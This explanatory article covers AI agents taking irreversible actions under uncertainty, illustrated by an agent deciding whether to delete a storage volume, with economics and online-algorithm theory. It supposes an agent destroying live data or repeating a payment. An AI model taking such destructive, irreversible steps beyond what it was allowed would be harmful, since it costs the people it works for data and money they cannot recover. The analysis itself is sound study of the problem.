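# Irreversible actions by AI agents under incomplete knowledge of their consequences

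## What are irreversible actions, and what does an agent not know when it takes one?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using tools to do things like read files, run commands, send messages, and move money. Many of these actions have no lasting effect or are easy to undo. An action is irreversible if neither the agent nor the people it works for have any way to restore the earlier state, as when the agent deletes the only copy of a file. Often the agent has to choose such an action before it knows what harm the action will do, and the harm becomes clear only when it is too late to choose differently.

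The problem is older than software agents. Economists encountered it in investments that rule out later opportunities, and computer scientists encountered it in programs that must act before receiving all their input. It now also arises when language models act as agents. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that a reader can discard a chatbot's wrong answer without anything changing outside the conversation, but an agent's wrong step changes a record, a payment or a machine.

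An agent told to free storage on a company's servers might find a volume, a block of storage that the system treats as a single disk. The volume is probably a stale copy of data that the company now keeps elsewhere, but it may hold live data that some service still needs. Deleting it would free space, but if the data is live and nobody has a backup, it would be lost for good, and the company might find out only when something stops working.

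### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by whether a later action can undo or offset them. A reversible action has an exact inverse, as when someone switches a setting on and can switch it off again. A compensable action has effects that nobody can erase but that a later action can offset at some cost. For example, a traveller can cancel a booked ticket but has to pay a cancellation fee. They call an action irreversible if no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive, as when someone deletes unique data without a backup.

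Taken literally, the definition of an irreversible action at the start includes the cancelled ticket, since the fee is not returned. Compensable actions like this one still need a separate term, because a known offset limits the loss from a mistake. When the two terms appear together, "irreversible" also means that no adequate offset exists.

Zhai and colleagues distinguish between rolling back an agent's context, which is the information it works from, and rolling back the state of the world. An operator can always restore the context to an earlier point, but can restore the world only in part. If the storage agent deletes the volume and the operator then rewinds its context to just before the deletion, the volume is still missing and the agent no longer has a record of deleting it.

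An action's name does not determine how reversible it is. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which builds a scale of reversibility for software tools, sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever took the action must have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. Finally, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

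Each condition can fail while the other two hold. If the company keeps a complete snapshot of the volume, an administrator who may restore snapshots can reverse the volume's deletion. An agent that may delete volumes but not restore them fails the condition of authority. The deletion is still reversible under the wider definition above, because the administrator is one of the people the agent works for. Without the snapshot, nobody can reverse the deletion. The condition about outsiders matters most for publishing and sending. Someone who removes a public message a minute after posting it can make the page look as it did before, but the people who read the message still know what it said.

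Restoring a file from an intact saved copy can destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi restored a whole file from a copy saved before an agent edited one paragraph and a second writer edited another. This brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. They also closed and reopened browser tabs that held unsaved drafts. Text in a plain text box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari, and text in a rich-text editor came back in none of the three. These small tests used artificial files and pages, so they can't tell us how often recovery fails in practice, but they show that the same type of action, such as closing a tab or editing a file, can be reversible in one setting and not in another.

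Whether an action can be reversed is separate from how bad it is. A hospital whose appointment system goes down for a day can switch it on again with its data intact, but the outage may do far more harm than permanently deleting a folder of unneeded files. Waghmare and Sufi also separate reversibility from severity, because people can suffer serious harm before any compensation reaches them. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes one precautionary principle for regulating irreversible harm and another for catastrophic harm, and an action may call for either without the other. Where a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. Where the worst outcome would be a catastrophe, they should take special precautions against that outcome.

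To call an action reversible, one has to say what must be restored. For the hospital's outage, that is the service and its data. Nobody can give the patients their day back, but the lost hours count towards the outage's severity. Sunstein (2010) acknowledges in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time flows. He offers two more specific meanings, one based on the value of staying flexible while the future is uncertain and the other on losses so distinctive that nothing else makes up for them. Both can apply to the storage agent, since it may gain by keeping the volume until it knows more, and the volume may hold records that no sum of money would replace.

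### Three kinds of ignorance

Some of what the storage agent does not know depends on future events. An auditor may ask for the old copy next year, and the agent cannot find out whether that will happen by inspecting the volume today. It can estimate the probability or wait.

Ignorance of the present is different because the fact already exists. Either a service is writing to the volume now or none is, and an agent with access to the right records could find out. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call it a "verification gap" when an agent cannot confirm something it needs to know before its next step. In one form of the gap, the agent guesses the current state and has no way to check. For instance, an agent working through a web browser may be relying on an outdated view of the page.

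An agent may also see some of an action's harms only after taking it. For example, a billing program might read one table on the volume once a month, through a connection that appears in no inventory. If the agent deletes the volume on the 3rd, every check it runs afterwards looks normal until the bills fail on the 30th. *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (Xu, Zariphopoulou and Zhang, 2024) models a milder case, in which a buyer chooses between an established product of known value and a new one of unknown value. Reviews give the buyer a noisy signal about the new product. Using the product gives a more accurate signal, but the buyer has to buy it first. The buyer can then return it for a fee, whereas the storage agent cannot undo the deletion.

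These three kinds of ignorance have different remedies. An agent can reduce its ignorance of the present by checking, and its ignorance of the future by waiting, if new information is coming. To find a late-seen cost, it needs some trial of the action itself, such as disconnecting the volume for a month before deleting it. The line between the present and the late-seen is not sharp. The billing program's connection existed all along, so an agent with a tool that could trace such connections would have been ignorant only of the present, while for an agent without one the connection is a late-seen cost.

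An agent may also be unable to tell whether an action it has already taken worked, which is a second form of Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's verification gap. The tool's reply may be unclear, or the change may take time to appear. If the agent repeats a payment because it can't tell whether the first one went through, it might pay twice.

### The order of events in a round

Theories of repeated choice divide time into rounds. In each round the agent observes what it can, acts, incurs any loss from the action, and observes again. Because the agent incurs the loss before it observes again, it may learn of the loss only at that next observation, or several rounds later, as with the billing program.

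In much of the theory, an agent knows what an action will cost before choosing it. *A Tale of Two Metrics* (Andrew, Barman and colleagues, 2015) compares two research traditions that differ on this. In online convex optimization, an agent repeatedly picks a point from a continuous range of options and learns the cost only after each choice. In a metrical task system, an agent moves between states separated by known distances, the cost of being in each state changes from round to round, and the agent sees the round's costs before it moves. Suppose the agent is in state A, this round costs 9 in A and 1 in B, and moving to B costs 3. An agent that sees these costs first will move to B, for a total cost of 4, whereas one that sees them only afterwards may well stay in A and incur a cost of 9.

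The gap widens as costs grow. *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions* (2020) notes that metrical task systems can allow unbounded costs because the agent sees the costs before it moves, so it can leave a state that is about to impose an infinite cost as long as another state's cost is finite. An agent that learns the cost only afterwards cannot do this. Yet *SCaLE* (2026) describes full knowledge of the current cost as a near-universal assumption in the main lines of work on online decisions with switching costs. The storage agent does not fit that assumption, because it cannot look up the cost of the deletion beforehand.

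### Keeping score over many rounds

A small game gives meaning to the remaining terms. An agent runs a job on one of two servers for three days, starting on server A. The daily costs are these:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Server B | 5 | 1 | 6 | 12 |

The agent stays on A for two days, then responds to the cost of 6 by moving to B for the third. Moving adds a switching cost, which is the cost of changing from one action or state to another, separate from the cost of being in either. Here the switching cost is 1, so the agent's total cost is 2 + 6 + 6 + 1 = 15.

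What the agent learns along the way depends on the feedback. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) illustrates two kinds with an investor who follows one financial expert a day. With full information, the investor knows every expert's advice and learns after each round what every available action would have cost. With bandit feedback, the investor buys advice from one expert, doesn't see the others' advice, and learns only the cost of the action taken. In the server game, full information after day 1 is the numbers 2 and 5, while bandit feedback is only the 2. Both kinds of feedback arrive after the choice. The storage agent is closer to the bandit case, since by keeping the volume it never learns whether deletion would have been harmless.

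Regret is the agent's total cost minus the total cost of a reference policy, usually the best single action in hindsight. Staying on A throughout would have cost 10, so the agent's regret is 15 − 10 = 5. For a switching cost of 1, Dekel and colleagues write regret over $T$ rounds as

$$R=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\ell_t(X_t)+\mathbf{1}[X_t\neq X_{t-1}]\bigr)-\min_{x}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(x).$$

Here $X_t$ is the action in round $t$, $\ell_t$ gives the cost of each action in that round, and the bracketed term adds 1 whenever the agent changes its action. (They count the first choice as a change as well; the server game does not.)

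The competitive ratio is the worst case, over all inputs, of the agent's cost divided by the cost of a planner who knows the whole future and moves whenever that lowers the total. Here that planner would use A, then B, then A again, at a cost of 2 + 1 + 2, plus 2 for the two moves, or 7 in total. The agent's cost is 15, about 2.1 times as much, so its competitive ratio is at least 2.1, ignoring the additive constant that formal definitions allow. This planner is a more demanding reference than the one used for regret, which subtracts the cost of a planner who never moves.

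The phrase "over all inputs" introduces an adversary, an imaginary opponent who picks the costs that hurt the agent most. If the agent's rule is to leave a server after any day that costs more than 5, an adversary who knows the rule sets a cost of 6 for server A on day 2 and for server B on day 3. A guarantee that holds against the adversary holds for every sequence of costs the model allows, so using one doesn't require believing that the world is hostile. In Dekel and colleagues' model, the adversary fixes all the costs before play begins, so an agent can partly protect itself by choosing at random.

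In the server game, nothing the agent does on day 1 changes the servers' prices on day 3. A deletion does change what the agent can do later, so modeling it requires a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Restarting a server, for example, might cost 1 and leave the server running with probability 0.95 and broken with probability 0.05. *Commitment Gap via Correlation Gap* (2025) sets out a version in which the decision-maker pays for the action and then observes the new state, which is random. An action is irreversible in this model if no later sequence of actions has any chance of returning to the state before it.

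### An infinite price for going back

Switching costs also put reversible and irreversible actions on a single scale. Suppose an agent makes a wrong choice that loses it 1 extra point in every round for 100 rounds, and it notices after the first round. If switching back takes away 5 points, the agent loses 6 in total. If switching back takes away 60, it loses 61. When the switching cost is above 99, the agent does better to stay with the wrong choice and lose the full 100, so raising the switching cost further makes no difference. Irreversible actions are at the end of this scale, where the switching cost is infinite, but a finite switching cost can have the same effect if it exceeds the losses that switching back could still prevent.

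In Xu and colleagues' model, the return fee sets how costly it is for a buyer to reverse a purchase. The buyer makes the first choice sooner when the fee is low, and leans towards the established product when it is relatively high. A single irreversible purchase is a special case of the model.

Deletion also differs from an ordinary switch in how hard it is to reverse. The distance between two states in a metrical task system is the same in both directions, so a move that is easy to make is equally easy to undo. Deleting the volume takes the agent almost no effort, but without a backup no amount of effort can restore it. A theorem that relies on equal distances in both directions therefore needs further argument before it applies to deletion.

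## When is it worth waiting before an irreversible action?

An agent that is unsure whether an action is safe can often wait, check or run a trial first. Each of these has drawbacks, and whether it is still worth doing depends on expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the storage agent gains 10 points for deleting the volume if it is stale, loses 1,000 if it is live, and gains nothing for keeping it. With a 0.5% chance that the volume is live, deleting it at once has an expected value of 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95 points. An agent that can only delete or keep the volume should therefore delete it, although it will destroy live data in about one of every 200 such cases.

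If a check always reveals whether the volume is stale, the agent can run it first and delete the volume only if it is stale. This raises the expected value from 4.95 to 0.995 × 10 = 9.95, before subtracting the value of the time and other resources the check uses. The increase of 5 is the expected loss the check prevents, 0.5% of 1,000, so the check is worth running if those resources are worth no more than 5. If they are worth 1, the expected value is 8.95. If the check means asking a person, the resources include that person's time.

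An agent without a perfect check may still be able to disconnect the volume for a day, leaving the data intact, and see whether anything fails. Suppose this trial reduces the payoff by 1 if the volume is stale and by 20 if it is live, since some service then goes down until the agent reconnects the volume. The trial is worth 0.995 × (10 − 1) − 0.005 × 20, or about 8.86, nearly as much as the perfect check.

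That figure assumes that a day without the volume always exposes a live one. A one-day trial would usually miss the billing program that reads the volume once a month. If the trial catches a live volume with probability $s$, and missing one means losing 1 for the trial and 1,000 for the deletion, the expected value is 3.95 + 4.905$s$. The trial beats immediate deletion once $s$ exceeds about 0.2, so even a fairly poor test can be worth running when the loss from running it is small and the possible loss from deletion is large.

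The value of a perfect check also depends on the probability $p$ that the volume is live. If $p$ is below about 0.99%, the agent would delete the volume without the check, so checking avoids an expected loss of 1,000$p$ points. If $p$ is higher, the agent would keep the volume without the check, so checking lets it gain 10 points when the volume is stale, an expected gain of 10(1 − $p$). The check is most valuable, at about 9.9 points, at the 0.99% threshold, where the agent is undecided between deleting and keeping. If checking reduces the agent's score by 1 point, it is worthwhile for any $p$ between 0.1% and 90%. The agent does better to delete the volume without checking when $p$ is below that range, and to keep it without checking when $p$ is above.

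All of this needs a probability that somebody can defend. Where nobody can, worst-case measures such as the competitive ratio do without one.

### Quasi-option value

Economists worked out the general argument for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry published similar arguments in 1974. Both concern someone who can take an irreversible step now or later, and who will know more later.

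Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the argument in its simplest form. In each of two periods, a decision-maker chooses whether to develop a tract of land ($d=1$) or preserve it ($d=0$), and nobody can undo development. The first period's benefit is $B_1(d)$. The second period's benefit, $B_2(d,\theta)$, also depends on an unknown $\theta$, which the decision-maker learns at the start of that period. Developing now is worth

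$$V(1)=B_1(1)+E[B_2(1,\theta)],$$

where $E$ stands for the expected value. Preserving now is worth

$$V(0)=B_1(0)+E\bigl[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\,B_2(1,\theta)\}\bigr],$$

because the decision-maker will pick the better use of the land after learning $\theta$.

Now suppose an analyst replaces the uncertain benefits with their averages and then picks the better average. The value of preserving becomes

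$$V^*(0)=B_1(0)+\max\bigl\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\,E[B_2(1,\theta)]\bigr\}.$$

The value of developing stays the same, because someone who has already developed the land has nothing left to decide. The shortcut's only error is therefore to undervalue preservation. Fisher includes himself among the "generations of benefit/cost analysts" who took the shortcut.

The size of the error is the quasi-option value:

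$$\text{QOV}=E\bigl[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),B_2(1,\theta)\}\bigr]-\max\bigl\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],E[B_2(1,\theta)]\bigr\}.$$

The quasi-option value is never negative, because someone who chooses after the news does at least as well, whatever the news is, as someone who settled beforehand on the option with the better average. The storage agent averages 9.95 if it chooses after the news and 4.95 if it settles beforehand, so the quasi-option value is 5, the same as the value of the perfect check.

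The argument does not depend on a dislike of risk, because an agent that cares only about the average still gains 5 by choosing after it knows. The agent should wait only if this gain, the quasi-option value, is larger than the loss from the delay. If the company loses 1 from the delay, the agent gains 5 − 1 = 4 by waiting. If the company needs the space urgently and would lose 6, the quasi-option value is still 5, but the agent should delete at once.

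Economists have disagreed over how quasi-option value relates to the option value in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on the theory of investment. Fisher argues that the two are formally equivalent. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) defines quasi-option value as the value of learning for someone who has already chosen to preserve, and Dixit and Pindyck's measure as the net value of waiting. The storage example supports Traeger's distinction, since with a delay cost of 6, the quasi-option value is 5 but the right to postpone the deletion is worth nothing. Fisher's equivalence holds only if the decision-maker would have waited even without the prospect of learning, because otherwise the remaining terms in the proof don't cancel.

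Fisher and Traeger agree that the gain from waiting comes from learning. In its account of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the opportunity to gather new information as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If the agent can find out whether the volume is live only by deleting it, then after waiting a month it faces the same choice between 4.95 and 0, and the company has paid for another month of storage.

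### How far must the benefit exceed the cost?

Dixit and Pindyck consider an investor who can pay a fixed cost $I$ at any time for a project worth $V$, and cannot get the money back. The project's value rises and falls at random, and the investor can watch it before paying. By investing, the investor gives up the chance to see whether the value falls, so $V$ has to exceed $I$ by enough to make up for that loss. The usual rule, which is to invest as soon as $V$ exceeds $I$, ignores this loss.

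Three rates determine how much is enough. One is the interest rate $r$. Another is the payout rate $\delta$, the yearly income from a finished project as a share of its value, which the investor misses while waiting. The last is the volatility $\sigma$, which measures how widely the value swings in a year. While the investor waits, the right to invest is worth $F(V)=AV^b$, where $A$ is a constant and $b$ is the solution greater than 1 of

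$$\tfrac12\sigma^2 b(b-1)+(r-\delta)b-r=0.$$

At the trigger value $V^*$, the investor is indifferent between waiting and investing, so the right to invest must be worth what investing would bring: $A(V^*)^b=V^*-I$. If $V^*$ is the best possible trigger, the two values must also change at the same rate there, so $bA(V^*)^{b-1}=1$. Dividing the first equation by the second gives $V^*/b=V^*-I$, and therefore

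$$V^*=\frac{b}{b-1}\,I.$$

If the interest and payout rates are both 4% and volatility is 20%, the equation for $b$ reduces to $b(b-1)=2$, so $b=2$ and the project must be worth twice its cost to justify investing now. Suppose it costs 100 and is now worth 150. Investing now would gain 50, but the right to invest later is worth 56.25, so the investor should wait. If the project were worth 200, investing now and keeping the right to invest later would each be worth 100.

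The factor of two depends on the volatility and the payout rate. At a volatility of 10%, the project needs to be worth only about 1.4 times its cost, and at 40% about 3.7 times. If the payout rate doubles to 8% while volatility stays at 20%, the required multiple falls to about 1.4, because each year of waiting forgoes more income.

An agent deciding whether to delete a storage volume should not use Dixit and Pindyck's factor of two. Their investor learns just by watching the market, which keeps producing new information. Whether the volume is in use is a fixed fact, and the agent may watch for a year without discovering it. The investor also cannot lose more than the cost of the project, whereas the agent can lose a hundred times what it hopes to gain.

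### When waiting is irreversible too

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) points out that waiting often closes off some options, which the argument so far has ignored. A government that requires power stations to install filters cannot recover the cost of the filters, which is a reason to wait until it knows more about the damage from pollution. But while it waits, the pollutant builds up and may do permanent harm, which is a reason to act early.

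Which reason is stronger depends on the case. Pindyck describes an earlier model by Charles Kolstad in which the pollutant never disperses and society learns over time how harmful it is. If society can recover the cost of cutting emissions, faster learning is a reason to pollute less at first. If part of that cost is unrecoverable, uncertainty can raise or lower emissions in the first period.

In Pindyck's model, the social cost of each unit of pollution drifts at random. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives a threshold for that cost above which the policy should be adopted. Uncertainty multiplies this threshold by $\gamma/(\gamma-1)$, which has the same form as the investment trigger, so more uncertainty means later action even though the pollution lingers. This is not a general argument for delay, because the model assumes that harm grows in proportion to the stock of pollutant and that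 the policy's whole cost is sunk.

The storage agent may face the same conflict, since it was asked to free space because a disk was filling up. If waiting a day brings a 1% chance that the disk fills and the company loses incoming records worth 600 points, the expected loss from waiting is 6 points, more than the 5 that certainty about the old volume is worth. The agent should then look for a faster check or another way to free space. If it finds neither, deleting at once is better on average than waiting. An agent that always treats inaction as safe will make the wrong choice in such cases.

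### When expecting to learn more favours a bigger step

Economists use the term "irreversibility effect" for the tendency to hold back when better information is coming. For an all-or-nothing choice with equal costs in the first period, the effect follows directly from the formula for quasi-option value. It can fail when the agent chooses an amount. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, notes that some conclusions about the option value need changing when the level of development can vary continuously.

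The effect can also reverse, so that the prospect of learning justifies a larger irreversible step now, because better information later reduces the reserve an agent needs. For example, an agent has 100 write-once discs and must archive one of two databases next month. Either database would fill 30 discs, and any discs left over after that will have no value. If the agent will not know which database to archive, it must archive both, so it has to keep 60 discs and can use 40 today. If it will find out in time, it needs to keep only 30 and can use 70 today.

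In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein proved a theorem about whether better information calls for a smaller or larger first step. The answer depends on how the future value added by one more unit of the first step varies with what the agent may come to believe. Better information calls for a smaller first step if the graph of this added value against beliefs is concave (curves downwards), and a larger one if it is convex (curves upwards). If the graph is neither, the theorem does not give an answer.

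*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, and that Epstein's condition applies to more kinds of problem. One case where the effect holds is when information becomes more valuable as the decision-maker keeps more flexibility. The disc example does not meet this condition, because an agent that has kept 60 discs can archive both databases and gains nothing from learning which one matters, while an agent that has kept 30 needs to know. The effect also fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption today for consumption later (a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution).

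Costs that change over time can also justify a larger start. Viscusi (1988), in *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels*, compares the best scale of an irreversible policy with the scale a short-sighted planner would choose. The best first step may be larger than the short-sighted one if every later expansion brings a new fixed cost, and it is at least as large if the benefit per unit is rising.

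These results matter for the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious harm. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich tested it in 2000 with a model in which consumption today adds to a future harm of unknown size, and science reveals more about that harm in the meantime. In the model, the prospect of learning calls for more prevention now if the coefficient of relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how strongly people dislike risk, is below 1, and for less if it is above 1. Economists often assume values above 1, so the model supports the principle only under conditions that may not hold. Sunstein's advice to give something up to keep options open has a similar limit. It is sound where the option is worth what is given up, and uncertainty alone does not show that it is.

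### Passive waiting and active testing

In Fisher's land example, the decision-maker learns $\theta$ simply by waiting, but software agents often have to investigate. The storage agent, for example, will learn little about the volume just by leaving it connected.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a similar difference for a firm adopting AI. The firm can deploy a system now, run a small pilot, or wait. It can benefit from better AI later in all three cases, but a system installed now captures only part of the improvement. The pilot costs $p$ and makes the firm better at using whatever technology arrives. It beats waiting only if it raises the expected present value of the later decision by at least $p$. Uncertainty alone does not justify a pilot, because uncertainty also raises the value of waiting, which costs nothing in the model.

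In one of Tewari's examples, the best available AI is expected to improve from 1 to 1.8, and an installed system would capture 20% of the improvement. Deploying is worth −0.098, waiting 0.014, and running the pilot 0.117. If the installed system would capture 80%, deploying is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI, chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from real companies.

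Tewari's firm learns how far AI has advanced whether or not it runs a pilot, but a pilot also adds skill. The storage agent gains no skill by disconnecting the volume as a trial, but it learns whether anything fails without the volume, which it would not learn by waiting. Tewari's advice to decide beforehand what result would lead to full commitment and what result would end the attempt applies to both. The agent might decide to delete the volume if nothing fails within 35 days, which is long enough to include one run of a monthly program. Without such a rule, the volume could stay disconnected indefinitely, taking up the space that the agent was supposed to free.

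A test should also stop when the next observation no longer justifies the time and resources it requires. In *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026) study a controller that chooses between a known reward and an uncertain one, which it can estimate from noisy observations. The model penalizes the controller for the time it takes and for the effort of moving towards either reward. Delay helps most when the two rewards are hard to tell apart and the penalty for waiting is small, just as the check on the volume is most useful when the agent is undecided.

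Each further observation helps less than the one before. If $\sigma$ is now the typical error of one observation, then after $j$ observations the next one can improve the expected reward by at most

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi j(j+1)}}.$$

In one example, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and each observation takes a unit of time that costs 0.05. After the first observation, the next could add at most 0.141, but after the eighth, the next could add at most about 0.024. Wang and colleagues prove that the controller in this example can ignore everything after the eighth observation without losing any value. Their proof requires an upper limit on the cost of reaching either reward that is lower than the cost of waiting for one more observation.

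They also let the observations become more accurate as the controller moves towards the uncertain reward. The best policy then sometimes moves towards that reward even though the known one currently looks better, because the controller's observations will be more accurate there. The drawback is that the controller may have to come back. Disconnecting the volume is a step of this kind. It brings the agent closer to deletion and lets it see what deletion would break, but the agent can still reconnect the volume.

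Sometimes the agent can learn the consequences of an irreversible action only by taking it. Waiting then helps only if the agent has a group of volumes to delete. Suppose the company has 100 volumes left from the same migration, and either all are stale or, with probability 0.5%, all are live. Deleting them together has an expected value of 100 × 4.95 = 495. If the agent deletes one and stops if something breaks, it risks only one loss of 1,000, and the expected value is 0.995 × 1,000 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 990. Deleting one first is better because the agent learns about the other 99 before deleting them. But it must wait long enough for any damage to show, and it learns less from the first deletion if the volumes differ from one another.

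Every calculation in this section uses the agent's own beliefs, which may leave out something that matters. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models the story of a governor in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. People began breeding cobras to collect it, some of the snakes escaped, and the number of cobras rose. In the model, the governor expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but gets −5. He is certain beforehand that nobody will breed snakes, so he would value any test at zero. Likewise, a storage agent that assigns zero probability to a volume being live will calculate that a check is worth 1,000 × 0 = 0.

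Halpern and colleagues contrast the governor, who at least learns of his mistake, with people who pray before every sunrise because they believe the sun would not rise otherwise. Since these people never skip the prayer, they never see evidence against the belief. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the action that looks best to the agent produces only observations that fit its beliefs, so neither the beliefs nor the action changes. An agent that keeps every volume it is unsure about can end up in the same position, because it never learns which deletions would have been harmless.

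As a partial remedy, they describe an agent that suspects its picture of the world is incomplete. For each action $a$, it estimates the probability $\xi(a)$ that the action will bring a surprise its present beliefs cannot explain, and it gives such surprises a value $v^*$. It then scores each action as

$$\xi(a)\,v^*+(1-\xi(a))\times(\text{expected value under its present beliefs}).$$

This gives the agent a reason to test even when it can't say what the test might find. But the numbers are hard to choose, since $v^*$ is the agent's guess at the value of something it cannot foresee. The formula also uses the same $v^*$ for every action, so it gives a surprise during a disconnection trial, when the agent can still reconnect the volume, the same value as one after deletion, when it is too late to save the data.

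## What can be guaranteed when each cost is seen before the agent moves?

Unlike the calculations about waiting, a competitive ratio does not require a probability that the volume is live. In *An Optimal On-Line Algorithm for Metrical Task System*, Borodin, Linial and Saks (1992) contrast this approach with that of mathematical economists, who usually build a probabilistic model of the future and act on that model.

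An agent is $c$-competitive if there is a constant $\kappa$ such that, for every sequence of costs,

$$\text{agent's cost}\le c\times\text{planner's cost}+\kappa,$$

where the planner is the one from the server game, who knows the whole future. The competitive ratio is the smallest $c$ for which this holds. If the agent makes random choices, its cost here means the average over those choices.

An agent with a low ratio can still lose a lot. If even the planner loses a million points, a ratio of 2 lets the agent lose two million. The ratio also describes the worst sequence, which may be rare, and Emek, Gil and colleagues (2023) note that many algorithms do better in practice than their guarantees. The constant $\kappa$ cannot grow with the number of rounds, so it hardly matters over thousands of rounds, but it may be as large as the whole loss for an agent that takes a single irreversible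 action.

### Renting or buying

The ski rental problem is this theory's simplest example of an irreversible purchase. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for $B$, and doesn't know how many days the season will last. *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals* (Cardas, Perotin and Simon, 2026) describes it as a model of the choice between irreversible one-time investments and recurring payments. The storage agent would face this problem if the company could pay 1 a day to keep the volume on disk or 10 once to move it to a permanent archive, and didn't know how long it must keep the data.

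If the season lasts $D$ days, the planner pays the smaller of $D$ and $B$. A skier who plans to buy on day $t$ pays $D$ if the season ends before then, and otherwise pays $t-1$ in rent plus $B$. The worst season for this skier ends on day $t$, just after the purchase. For $B=10$, the results are:

| Day of purchase | Length of worst season | Skier pays | Planner pays | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
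| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 29 | 10 | 2.9 |

Buying on day $B$ is best. If the season ends earlier, the skier has only rented and pays the same as the planner. If it lasts $B$ days or more, the skier pays $2B-1$ and the planner $B$, so the ratio is

$$\frac{2B-1}{B}=2-\frac1B.$$

No other fixed buying day has a lower ratio than day $B$. A skier who buys on an earlier day $t$ has a ratio of $1+(B-1)/t$, which is higher because $t$ is smaller than $B$. Buying later also raises the ratio, because it adds rent while the planner's cost stays at $B$. A skier who never buys has no finite ratio.

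These ratios use $\kappa=0$. With $\kappa=10$, a skier who bought on the first day would be 1-competitive, even though that is the worst choice in the table.

An adversary can do this much damage only by knowing the day of purchase. Suppose the skier picks the day at random and the adversary knows the method but not the result. To simplify the mathematics, let time run continuously and measure both time and money in units of $B$, so that the skis cost 1 and renting them until time 1 costs 1 as well. In the best method, which Cardas and colleagues restate, the skier has bought by time $t\le1$ with probability

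$$F(t)=\frac{e^t-1}{e-1}.$$

If the season ends at time $t\le1$, the skier's average cost has two parts, one for having bought at some earlier time $x$ and one for having rented throughout:

$$\int_0^t(1+x)\frac{e^x}{e-1}\,dx+t\,\bigl(1-F(t)\bigr)=\frac{te^t}{e-1}+\frac{t(e-e^t)}{e-1}=\frac{e}{e-1}\,t.$$

The planner pays $t$, so the ratio is $e/(e-1)$, or about 1.58, if the season ends by time 1. The ratio is the same for later endings, because the skier has certainly bought by time 1 and neither cost changes afterwards. The adversary therefore gains nothing by choosing one ending over another.

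This is an average, and a skier who buys only once may do much worse. The skier has about a 6% chance of buying before time 0.1. If the season then ends at 0.1, the skier has paid more than ten times as much as the planner. These results should average out over many separate purchases, but someone making a single irreversible purchase may prefer to buy on the fixed day, which guarantees a ratio of at most 2.

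### Signals and forecasts

Cardas and colleagues improve on both ratios by giving the skier a signal at a uniformly random moment in the season. The signal contains no message, but an early one is more likely in a short season than in a long one. The best ratio falls to about 1.478 for a skier who follows a fixed rule and about 1.438 for one who also randomises. A simple rule achieves 1.489. If skis cost 10 days' rent, a skier using this rule rents for the whole season if the signal comes within about 1.2 days, and buys at day 10 if it comes between day 1.2 and day 3.7. If no signal has come by day 3.7, the skier buys at once.

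A forecast can help more, but it may be wrong. Kim and Fan (2026), in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, study forecasts that give a probability for each length of season. In one example, skis cost 3 to buy and 1 a day to rent, and the season lasts one day with probability 0.8 and five days with probability 0.2. Buying at once costs 3, and always renting costs 1.8 on average. Renting on the first day and buying on the second costs 1.6 on average, because a season that reaches a second day will last five. Someone who trusts a forecast of a single season length would miss this option, because they would either buy at once or never buy.

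To limit the damage from a bad forecast, Kim and Fan use it to choose the day of purchase only within a range from $\lambda B$ to $B/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The ratio is then at most $1+1/\lambda-1/B$, however wrong the forecast is. With $B=10$ and $\lambda=\tfrac12$, the skier buys between day 5 and day 20 and has a ratio of at most 2.9, the figure for day 20 in the table. A smaller $\lambda$ widens the range, so the skier can gain more from a good forecast but also lose more from a bad one. *Analyzing the effect of prediction accuracy on the distributionally-robust competitive ratio* (2026) derives a minimum accuracy that a forecast of the season's range must reach before it can improve the guarantee.

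### Many states and changing costs

The skier makes one decision and never has a reason to regret owning skis. In a metrical task system, the costs can turn against any state, so the agent may need to move many times. The system has $n$ states, with a distance $d(s,s')$ between each pair. In round $t$, the agent sees a list $c_t$ of what the round will cost in each state. It then chooses its state $s_t$ and pays for the move and for the round, so its total cost is

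$$\sum_{t\ge1}\bigl[d(s_{t-1},s_t)+c_t(s_t)\bigr].$$

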